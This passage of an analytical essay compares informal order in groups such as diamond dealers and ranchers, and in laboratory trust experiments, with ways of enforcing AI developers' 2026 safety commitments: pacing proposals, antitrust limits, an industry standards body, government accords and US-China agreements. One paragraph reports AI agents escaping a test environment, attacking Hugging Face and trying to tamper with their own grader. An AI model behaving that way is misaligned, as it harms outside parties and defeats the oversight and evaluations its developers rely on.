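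A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested talk and punishment separately and together. Earlier games had found that people cooperate more when they can punish each other, but in those games costs and benefits rose in proportion to what players did. In a fishery, each extra boat does more harm than the last. When the experiment used costs like these, letting players talk worked significantly better than letting them punish each other, which raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also talk.

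Agreements that nobody could enforce did more good than penalties, which is the opposite of what Hobbes would have predicted. One reason may be that the players have a practical problem as well as a moral one. They need to work out how much the group should take and how to divide it, and fines don't help with either. Talking isn't always enough, as Pasadena and its neighbours found before their lawsuit, but they had far more at stake than laboratory players do.

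### A court that works half the time

Better courts don't always lead to better behaviour. In *More Order with Less Law* (2001), Bohnet, Frey and Huck argued that an unreliable court may be worse than one that hardly works, and tested the idea on 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard.

In their game, the first player decides whether to make a deal with the second. If she refuses, each gets 50 cents. If she accepts and he keeps the deal, each gets $1.50. If he breaks it, a card drawn from a pile decides whether the court acts. If it does, she gets her $1.50 and he pays the legal costs, which leave him with $1.20. If it doesn't, he gets $2.50 and she gets 20 cents. Bohnet and colleagues used courts that acted with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, which gives these average results when the second player breaks a deal:

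| Chance that the court acts | The cheat gets | The victim gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

With the strong court, the second player earns less by cheating than the $1.50 he would get by being honest, so even a selfish person keeps the deal. Cheating pays very well when the court is weak. The first player knows this, and if she is cheated she gets less than the 50 cents she could have by refusing, so she deals only with people who seem honest.

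The trouble comes with the middling court. Cheating still pays, but a victim now gets 85 cents on average, which is better than refusing. So the first player makes a deal with anybody, including people she expects to cheat her. (With these payoffs, the troublesome range runs from a probability of about 0.23 to about 0.77.)

Bohnet and colleagues then suppose that some people dislike cheating so much that they never do it, and that whichever type of person earns more money gradually becomes more common. Under the weak court, honest people earn more because only they get deals. Under the middling court, cheats earn $1.85 and honest people $1.50, so honesty dies out. Under the strong court, both types behave alike and earn the same. Breaches are therefore most common under the middling court.

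This prediction depends on people being able to tell who is honest. If the signs of honesty are too unreliable, cheats get plenty of deals even under the weak court, and the prediction reverses. People in a close-knit group read these signs better than strangers in a city do, so a weak court may do less harm in a village.

In the experiment, players met a different partner in each of nine rounds. Each group spent three rounds under either a weak, a medium or a strong court, and the other six under a weak one. After every round, the players heard how many people had made deals and how many had kept them.

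The strong court worked at once, and 12 of the 14 pairs completed a deal in every round. Under the middling court, almost every first player made a deal, but only 30 per cent of pairs completed one. The weak court did badly at first. Second players kept 41 per cent of the deals they were offered in the fourth round, but 77 per cent by the ninth. About half of the second players under the weak court cheated at first and later became honest. None of them went back to cheating, even in the last round, when someone who had been honest only to win more deals would have had no reason to stay honest.

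These results support the theory about how honesty develops more strongly than they support the title. In the last round, first players offered only about half of the possible deals. After refusals, 38 per cent of all pairs completed a deal, a rate slightly higher than under the middling court and much lower than under the strong one. The growth in honesty was also uneven. In the Berkeley group that had a weak court throughout, completed deals rose from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10, with a peak of 7. In the equivalent Harvard group, 6 of the 17 pairs completed a deal in the first round and 5 in the last.

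The middling court did better than the weak one by another reasonable measure, the players' combined earnings. A broken deal earns the two players $2.70 in total, while a refusal earns them $1.00. Pairs earned an average of about $2.96 per round under the strong court, $2.67 under the middling court and $1.95 in the last round under the weak court. People who can't rely on a court lose more from the deals they never make than from being cheated. The surveys of managers also suggest this, since belief in the courts mattered most for dealings with newcomers.

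(Neither measure includes the cost of running the court. The middling court also had only three rounds, and the theory predicts that behaviour under it would have become worse with time.)

Another group of 16 people kept the same partner throughout. Although the court acted only one time in ten, most of these pairs completed their deals, and all eight did so in the eighth round. In the ninth and last round, no pair made a deal. The group is tiny, but it illustrates that repeat dealing can replace a court, but can fail suddenly when both sides know the relationship is about to end, as it does for creditors of a bankrupt cotton merchant.

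### When trust needs some enforcement

Bohnet and colleagues varied the court and observed how trust responded, whereas Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, varied the court and trust separately. They ran 37 laboratory markets in Zurich, most of them in 2011 and 2012. In each, seven employers offered contracts to ten workers over a series of periods, usually 15. A contract named a wage and the effort the employer wanted, on a scale from 1 to 9. More effort always created more value than it cost the worker, but no court could make the worker supply it.

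To create trust, the researchers showed some employers the results of an earlier session in which workers had responded to good wages with hard work. They showed other employers the results of a session in which workers had made little effort however much they earned. Both sets of results were real, and they changed employers' expectations as intended.

In the weakest setting, employers could promise any wage and then pay less, and nobody could recognise a past partner. By the end, employers typically promised more than 40 and paid less than 10. They kept their word in about one deal in eight. Workers learned to ignore the promises, and their effort averaged about 2.5. Employers who had started out trusting did no better than the others.

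The researchers next made the promised wage binding. Trusting employers now offered more, and some workers responded with more effort, but others took the higher wage and did the minimum. As employers gradually learned that generous offers weren't profitable on average, they cut wages, and most of the benefit of trust disappeared.

In the strongest setting, wages were still binding, and employers could also recognise workers they had hired before. Employers who started out trusting offered good wages, kept the workers who performed well and stopped making good offers to the rest, which produced large gains until close to the end of the game. Employers who expected laziness never offered enough to learn that they were wrong about some workers. The same improvement in enforcement therefore helped a great deal where people trusted each other, but very little elsewhere.

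In the last of these settings, which Bartling and colleagues call strong contract enforcement, the court enforced only the wage, just as it had in the setting before. The improvement came from employers remembering who had worked well, a form of reputation. By enforcing the wage, which a judge could check, the court made it worthwhile for employers and workers to build relationships that supported the rest of the deal. The theory of formal and informal contracts inside firms suggests that courts can have this effect.

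The experiment can't show whether the employers needed the court once they could recognise the workers, because it had no version with familiar partners and unenforceable wages. Bohnet's small group of fixed pairs suggests that some employers might have managed without it.

In 2023 Bartling and colleagues added a version in which every employer could see how every worker had performed, including for other employers. They found that this could make up for the employers' initial distrust. It gave employers the kind of information that diamond dealers or ranchers would get from better gossip, and it required no additional coercion.

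The source of a rule may matter as much as its strength. *Trust and the Law* (2022), which reviews experiments of this kind, finds that people become less willing to trust each other when the experimenter or a single player imposes a rule, while rules that a group adopts by referendum tend to increase cooperation. Maine's lobster zones might benefit from this effect because they hold votes on trap limits. But groups that vote for a rule may have been more cooperative to start with, and many rules have to bind people who voted against them.

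### The experimenter as a background state

In these experiments, every player relies on the experimenter, an authority who guarantees the payments, knows who everybody is and keeps the peace. Anyone using the results against Hobbes would have to explain why that authority doesn't matter.

The guaranteed payments in these experiments are the easiest feature to overlook. Whenever the court in Bohnet's game acted, the victim got her $1.50 in full, because the cheat couldn't hide his winnings, leave the country or declare bankruptcy. Even the weakest court was weak only in how often it acted. Richman doubts that a real court could collect as reliably where diamonds are involved. When players fine each other, the experimenter also collects the fine for them, so a player can punish anybody without allies or a weapon.

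The experimenter also makes participants identifiable. Employers in the Zurich experiment could reward a good worker because the researchers gave each worker a number and prevented anyone from changing it or using someone else's. Outside the laboratory, a group has to establish for itself who people are, as prison gangs do by vouching for their members.

Most importantly, nobody in the experiments gets hurt. A cheated player at Berkeley lost at most $1.30 compared with an honest deal, and received $5 for turning up regardless. Unlike a prisoner or a Somali herder, she didn't have to consider whether a man she refused to deal with would attack her later. An experimenter can let players steal from each other, but the rules then allow theft, and the experimenter decides how much a thief can take and pays the thief at the end.

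A laboratory with no court for contracts is therefore most like a peaceful country with useless civil courts, as Vietnam roughly was in the 1990s. Managers there couldn't sue, but the country had a government and police. The surveys and experiments are evidence of what contract enforcement adds once people are safe, and they suggest that it adds most among strangers. They can't show what would happen to a business relationship or a boycott if people lost that safety too.

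The laboratory makes informal order look better than it is in one way, because shunning carries little risk when the person you shun can't retaliate. But it also removes much of what informal order normally depends on. Most of Bohnet's players were anonymous, met each partner once and went home after 45 minutes, while Shasta County ranchers could expect to live next to each other for years.

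## Agreements among AI developers and the governments behind them

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, this was the first time a big AI company had verifiably lost control of its own model in a formal test.

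The attack gave AI developers a common problem, much as Three Mile Island had given nuclear utilities one. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all developers improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He suggested three steps. First, each developer would admit outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

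A company can admit evaluators without anyone else's consent, and Anthropic said it would. The other steps need partners, who may cheat. So for each arrangement we can ask what Richman asked about diamond dealers and ranchers, which is what finally happens to someone who breaks the rule and keeps refusing to make amends.

### Slowing down alone

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and temporarily stopped work on its next model. Anthropic slowed down in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Amodei describes such measures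 as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Nobody could punish Anthropic for ending the experiment early. It has made no contract with its rivals, and it has said publicly that it may change its mind. Its restraint lasts as long as its managers want it to, or as long as they think employees, customers and investors would object if it ended.

Amodei (2026) thinks recruits can do a great deal to spread responsible practices among AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is the reverse of a reputational sanction, since the cautious company gains staff and the others have to copy it to compete. The effect could be strong in an industry that depends on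 a small number of researchers, but the only evidence for it here is Amodei's own account.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that a company has more influence over its rivals if it leads the field, so Anthropic's strategy gives other companies a reason to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety.

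Investors didn't punish the delay, at least at first. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading can't show how shareholders would react if the delay lasted a year and a competitor took Anthropic's customers.

The embedded evaluators should make any promise easier to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's reputation is worth 90 to it, and that outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of hearing about a broken promise. The company will resist temptations worth up to 27. If evaluators raise that chance to 90 per cent, it will resist temptations worth up to 81. The chance of hearing about a broken promise is the *p* in the formula for the honest trader, and raising it requires no new powers of coercion.

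Amodei compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But bank supervisors work for an agency that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while the evaluators can only report what they find. The evaluators may also depend on money from the company they evaluate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient, although a firm caught hiding a problem would risk its other business.

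### The request for an antitrust waiver

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, so Amodei wants developers to coordinate. He suggested that they might limit their computing power, how they train models or their use of AI to improve AI. He admitted that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and Holland & Knight quote a footnote that mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions".

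Under antitrust law, a promise among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks like a promise to produce less, and if a court sees it that way, the agreement is illegal per se. Good intentions may not help much even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

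Holland & Knight thinks a court would look very differently at companies that fund safety research together but decide separately how fast to develop. That leaves considerable room for cooperation. A legal briefing on Mondaq points to a 2014 policy from the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. AI companies could probably use the same approach to warn each other about a flaw in a model or a new kind of misuse. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or what their next models could do would be harder to defend legally.

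| What developers might do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Report attacks and flaws in models to each other | Low, if they leave out business plans |
| Test models jointly or pay for safety research | Usually manageable |
| Agree that a model must pass certain tests before release | Depends on the details and on who is shut out |
| Agree to train less often or with less computing power | High |

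Current and former officials showed little enthusiasm for a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with a waiver "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing law covered dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that companies could work together on safety without a waiver, because the law doesn't forbid it.

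The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects answers from antitrust experts, who mostly agreed. The most common answer was that Congress shouldn't pass an exemption but that agency guidance would help. One contributor warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another objected to any test that weighs safety against competition, partly because of the engineers' case.

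These replies are reasonable about sharing information but don't address Amodei's main request. Telling a company that it may pool data about cyberattacks won't help if it needs an enforceable promise from its rivals before it can slow down. Kanter says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. That may be true of a product that harms only its buyers, since the maker loses their business. It is less obviously true if a careless company can endanger people who never dealt with it, or if a careful one loses its market by waiting.

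Guidance also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. It tells companies whom the agencies themselves intend to sue, though a judge may find it persuasive. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued the four developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accuse the developers of agreeing to slow down, which they say made paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers too. They say the coordination began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

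The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to develop more slowly for safety. They object to companies arranging the slowdown privately, which their lawyer thinks would leave AI in the hands of self-serving businesses. The plaintiffs share some fears about AI with Amodei's critics in Congress, but they want the courts to protect competition, while the critics want a ban.

To win, the subscribers will have to prove an agreement existed, and public statements alone aren't enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei and would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Competitors may each decide to slow down after reading the same essay, just as cotton merchants may each decide to demand cash from a mill that hasn't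 paid its debts. Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

A New York court will hold a diamond dealer to his promise to arbitrate, but an American court would probably refuse to enforce AI companies' promise to slow down, and in such lawsuits it might award damages against the companies that had kept it. In the repeated game, traders without courts stayed honest if their *δ* was at least 0.5. If lawsuits reduce each company's payoff by 1 for every year it honours the agreement, mutual honesty brings 2 instead of 3, and the threshold rises to 0.75, so the state makes the companies' promises less reliable than they would be with no courts at all.

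That may still be the right policy, because the suspicion of a cartel isn't foolish. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading American companies a cartel. Karpf (2026) complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A slowdown could protect both the public and the leaders' profits, and an outsider would have trouble telling which purpose the leaders cared about. It would be a better sign if they accepted limits that burdened them more than their smaller competitors.

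### A Standards Authority without a state

The developers' main plan for a permanent body came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers, and expected the industry to provide most of the money. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

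The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies would go ahead with the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but dropped that plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hadn't said how it would enforce these standards.

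A claim has circulated that the Standards Authority launched in October, but its founders have not confirmed it. As of December 2026, it is safer to treat the Authority as a plan.

The comparison with FINRA makes the plan sound stronger than it is, because FINRA's power over stockbrokers rests on federal law. Membership in the Standards Authority would be voluntary, and no public agency would supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA. A developer it expelled could keep training models, just as a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals.

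Customers or insurers might give the Standards Authority more power by dealing only with members in good standing. A bank, for example, might refuse to buy from a developer that had failed an audit. But the more expulsion hurt a developer, the more likely a court would be to treat it as an illegal boycott, at least if no public body supervised the Authority.

The Standards Authority might still be useful. Like INPO's visiting inspectors, engineers from rival developers may notice shortcuts that an official would miss. Its standards could also gain legal force indirectly, because courts often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a developer ignored a standard and its model then hurt someone, the victim's lawyers could show the standard to the jury. This would put the Standards Authority partly in the shadow of the law even if no official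 joined its board.

### Promises made to governments

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to meet regularly, to establish safety standards and to set up four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists:

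1. Internal controls, during training and use, to check that a model doesn't break into other systems or create biological, chemical or cyber dangers.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor to assess the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to read the reports and make sure that managers act on them.

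The Accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". If managers ignore an auditor, the company's own directors are supposed to intervene, but the Accord has no provision for directors who fail to do so.

Company law might offer another way to hold those directors accountable. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf if they knowingly ignore serious warnings. The committee will receive the sort of report that could later prove the directors knew. But such suits rarely succeed, and they compensate the company for its own losses, so shareholders would have little to sue over if a reckless decision made money and hurt only outsiders.

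The companies and the administration set some of the missing dates on 3 December. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it would introduce its controls. The companies committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

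The dates make the Accord easier to check, since by February anybody will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor had enough access, or whether the minimum standards a company wrote for itself are demanding. The officials who arranged the meeting belong to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* says that its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. The task force may therefore be reluctant to embarrass an American company for falling behind on safety paperwork.

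The FTC has more power than the task force. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Baker Botts reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation of several AI companies on that basis. Under the FTC's usual test, a company deceives people if it says or does something likely to mislead a reasonable customer about a matter that would affect the customer's choices.

A broken promise to follow an industry code can meet that test. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. The FTC had accused Google, among other things, of falsely claiming to follow an advertising association's code of conduct. Google did not have to adopt the code, but once it claimed to follow it, the FTC could act against it for not doing so.

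The FTC could probably use the same reasoning if a company told customers that it complied with the Accord while knowing it had never hired an auditor. Other breaches would be harder to pursue. A company that said it "will aim" to hold a meeting hasn't lied if the meeting is late. A promise made at a ceremony in Washington may not have influenced anyone's decision to subscribe. And a company that openly withdraws from the Accord no longer makes a claim that could mislead people, so the FTC could enforce the commitment only while the company still claimed to follow it.

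The punishment might also be mild. Google paid a large sum because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier case. A first offence usually ends with an order about future conduct, and the company risks heavy fines only if it disobeys. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which complicates matters further.

Canada and five other countries signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down if things go badly wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

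### Rules that an official can enforce

Governments can already penalize AI developers for breaking some of their promises. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer doesn't follow its own plan, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Because the company writes most of the rules that the state enforces, this is somewhat like a court enforcing the private rules of the Diamond Dealers Club, except that the club's members can also punish each other.

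A million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on a single model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models with much larger fines, of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules require the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents.

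Even a maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue may be too small to deter a developer. Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion could earn an extra $4 billion by skipping some tests and releasing a model early. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, so the developer would profit even if it were certain to be caught. But the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from Europe, losing that market would cost it $10 billion a year. This gives the Commission some influence over companies in California, though less over a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

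Two other California bills deal with the people who check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state, which would publish a list of them and take reports of misconduct. SB 813, also from 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

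| Rule | What it asks for | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published safety plan, which the developer has to follow | California's attorney general, by seeking penalties |
| SB 813, as introduced | Nothing compulsory, but a certified developer gains a legal defence | The private certifier, by withdrawing the certificate, and the attorney general, by withdrawing approval from the certifier |
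| AB 1405, as introduced | Registration of AI auditors | State officials, who would receive complaints about them |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | The European Commission, by fines or by restricting the model |

SB 813 resembles a proposal that the American policy writer Dean Ball published the same year. Ball wanted the government to license several private overseers. A developer could choose one, follow its safety standards and let it check the work. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The overseer could remove that protection if the developer broke the standards, and the government could cancel the licence of an overseer that tolerated its clients' breaches.

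Ball hoped to combine private expertise with public authority. Private overseers could pay for good engineers and rewrite their standards quickly, whereas legislators tend to set rules that soon go out of date. Competition might push the overseers to find cheaper ways of making models safe, but it might equally make them lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Ball relies on the threat of losing their licences to prevent that, so officials would still need to know enough to recognise a lenient overseer.

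The proposal also depends on developers' fear of lawsuits, which is a poor deterrent against the worst disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $50 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though doing so would prevent $200 billion of expected harm. Protection from lawsuits is therefore worth little to the company, and the overseer's threat to withdraw it is weak.

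In his second essay, Amodei asks for stronger measures. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. Regulators could block the model's training, use or release. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, which may be a sign that even a willing company will do less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

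Amodei no longer thinks that voluntary restraint is enough, because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he still wanted companies to set standards together while legislators worked on a law, though even then he considered regulation the most effective way to reach unwilling companies. Although informal order usually has good prospects in an industry with a handful of developers who all know each other, he worries that a single defection in this industry may do more damage than the others can repair by shunning the defector afterwards.

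Congress had not acted on any of this by early December. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The US government could carry out either their bill or Amodei's outline with its ordinary powers, but those powers don't extend beyond its borders.

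### Washington and Beijing

If the American or Chinese government broke an agreement about AI, no court could order it to comply and no regulator could fine it. The other government could retaliate only with its own measures, such as export controls, sanctions or a faster AI programme.

The United States and China have agreed on a little. After a state visit by Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Each side can use a hotline without trusting the other much. If an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and attacks American computers, both governments are better off if Washington learns that it was an accident. Neither gains much by keeping quiet about such an accident while the other prepares to retaliate.

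A joint slowdown is harder, because each government might prefer that only the other slow down. Trump has shown no interest in one. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down such calls within days of the summit. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins".

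Amodei wants a deal with China but also wants to keep advanced chips away from it, because he thinks the United States can safely slow down only if it stays ahead. Chinese state media took the plan as an attempt to hold China back, and China Daily compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Restricting chips does make a deal harder to keep. China has less reason to protect an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, and in the repeated game a party with less to lose from a breakdown is more likely to cheat.

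The other obstacle is that cheating may go unnoticed for a while. In the game, a trader discovers at once that his partner has cheated. Suppose instead that a government can secretly break a slowdown for *k* months before the other finds out and the agreement collapses. It gets *T* in each of those months and *P* in every month afterwards, so honesty pays only if

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

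With the same payoffs as before, the right-hand side is 0.5. Suppose each government values a payoff next month at 0.9 times the same payoff this month, perhaps because it thinks the race may soon be over. It will keep the agreement if it expects the other to catch any cheating within six months, since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53. If it could hide the cheating for seven months, the figure would fall to 0.48 and it would do better to cheat.

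Inspectors could therefore make an agreement possible without any power to punish, as long as they could find a secret training programme soon enough for the other side's retaliation to matter. But inspection again raises Hobbes's problem of who performs first, because the first government to admit inspectors shows its rival where its laboratories are and how far they have got.

The calculation also assumes that retaliation would still hurt after six months. If a government believed that a short lead in AI would leave it permanently stronger than its rival, it would expect to do well even after the agreement collapsed, and its *P* would be higher than 1. If *P* reached 3, the payoff each side gets from keeping the agreement, cheating would be the better choice even if it were detected immediately.

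## Does dependence on a state defeat the reply to Leviathan?

No court enforces promises between Washington and Beijing, and critics and defenders of Leviathan disagree about whether such promises can hold without one. Each side tends to claim more than its evidence supports, and setting out the dispute in numbered steps makes this easier to see.

The Leviathan argument for AI runs like this:

1. People will keep a costly rule only if they can rely on others to keep it.
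2. They can rely on others only if some common power is able to compel everyone.
3. AI could do so much damage that rules about the most dangerous systems have to bind nearly everybody who could build one.
4. Today's governments can't compel all of those people, and nobody can compel the governments.
5. So safety requires a greater concentration of power than exists now.

The reply from informal orders attacks the need for a common power:

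6. Dealers, ranchers and fishers rely on each other to keep costly rules although no common power compels them.
7. So people can rely on each other without a common power, and AI developers might do the same.

The objection concerns the evidence for that reply:

8. Those groups lived under states whose courts, licences, police or threats affected how they behaved.
9. So they don't show what people can do without a common power.

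Even if the objection succeeds completely, the Leviathan argument remains unproved. The dealers would no longer be a counterexample to the claim that people need a common power, but someone would still have to show that the dealers would stop paying each other if the state vanished. The case for concentrating power also depends on today's governments being too weak, and the objection doesn't show that they are, because the states behind the dealers and ranchers were ordinary governments.

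### What each group had behind it

States supported these groups in quite different ways, and a group that had one kind of support often lacked another.

| Case | Court enforcement | Licences or property rules | Physical security | Threatened regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York diamond dealers | Courts confirm awards and turn away members' lawsuits | Little | Ordinary policing | No sign of it |
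| Cotton merchants | Courts enter awards as judgments | Federal officials grade the cotton | Ordinary policing | No sign of it |
| Maghribi traders | Disputed | Rulers permitted the Jewish courts | Unclear | No sign of it |
| Shasta County ranchers | Almost none | Land titles and open-range rules | Ordinary policing | Occasional petitions to close the range |
| Maine lobster gangs | None for their territories | State licences and size limits | Police act on shootings, rarely on cut traps | Bills on trap limits, which kept failing |
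| Raymond Basin water users | A decree bound them all | Water rights | Ordinary policing | None, but a trial if talks failed |
| Nuclear utilities | Little | Federal licences | Ordinary policing | Strong |
| Chemical companies | None behind their codes | Compulsory reports of toxic releases | Ordinary policing | Present, but the industry punished nobody |
| Pirates | None | None | None, and a navy hunted them | None |
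| Prison gangs | None for contraband | Officials decide where prisoners live | Guards, up to a point | Lockdowns after riots |
| Somalis after 1991 | No central courts | No central government to set them | Clans and militias | None |
| Californian gold miners, 1848–49 | Local *alcaldes* | No legal title, but hopes of one | Very little | None |
| AI developers, 2026 | Possible for false claims to customers, unlikely for a joint slowdown | Safety rules in California and the EU | Ordinary policing | Strong |

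Court enforcement seems the easiest form of state support to do without. Shasta's ranchers managed with almost none, and so did Vietnamese manufacturers in the 1990s. The threat of regulation had little effect on the chemical companies but more on nuclear utilities, whose regulator could close a plant.

It is harder to tell how much physical security matters. The modern groups that relied mainly on gossip, shunning or expulsion all had police nearby, so we can't compare them with similar groups that didn't. Physical security may still be the most important column in the table, because shunning somebody is much riskier without police.

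### Testing the three claims

The objection disqualifies most of the cases that people usually cite to show that order needs no state at all. The main exceptions are pirates, prisoners, Somalis after 1991 and the first gold miners. These cases are enough to refute the unqualified claim that people can't rely on each other without a common power. But much of the order these groups kept was brutal, and it often depended on who had the most armed friends, so few people would offer them as models for AI companies.

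The claim that order needs a state but seldom has to use it survives this objection, which more or less restates it. If dealers pay their debts because a judge is available, then a judge with little to do can support a large trade. The objection does correct the exaggeration that a state people seldom use must be doing little.

The objection even helps an opponent of Bostrom who claims that order needs no more power than existing states hold. If ranchers and diamond dealers behave because of a sheriff and a few judges, an ordinary state was enough. The weak point of this claim is the inference from ranchers and diamond dealers to AI.

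### How much state is enough?

The best defence of the reply is to concede that there was a state in the background but point out that its power was limited. A New York judge can order a bank to hand over one dealer's money after a hearing, and a Californian sheriff can arrest a rancher who shoots his neighbour, but neither can watch the whole population or give orders to a foreign government. So even if dealers need the judge, it doesn't follow that the world needs the mass surveillance Bostrom describes.

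AI developers already live under this kind of state. Their managers and data centers are easy to find, and a company that sabotaged a rival's machines would have to deal with the police. A developer can therefore refuse to share research with a careless rival, or warn customers about that rival, without fearing an armed response. A defender of the reply can drop any claim about statelessness and still argue that developers might discipline each other under existing governments.

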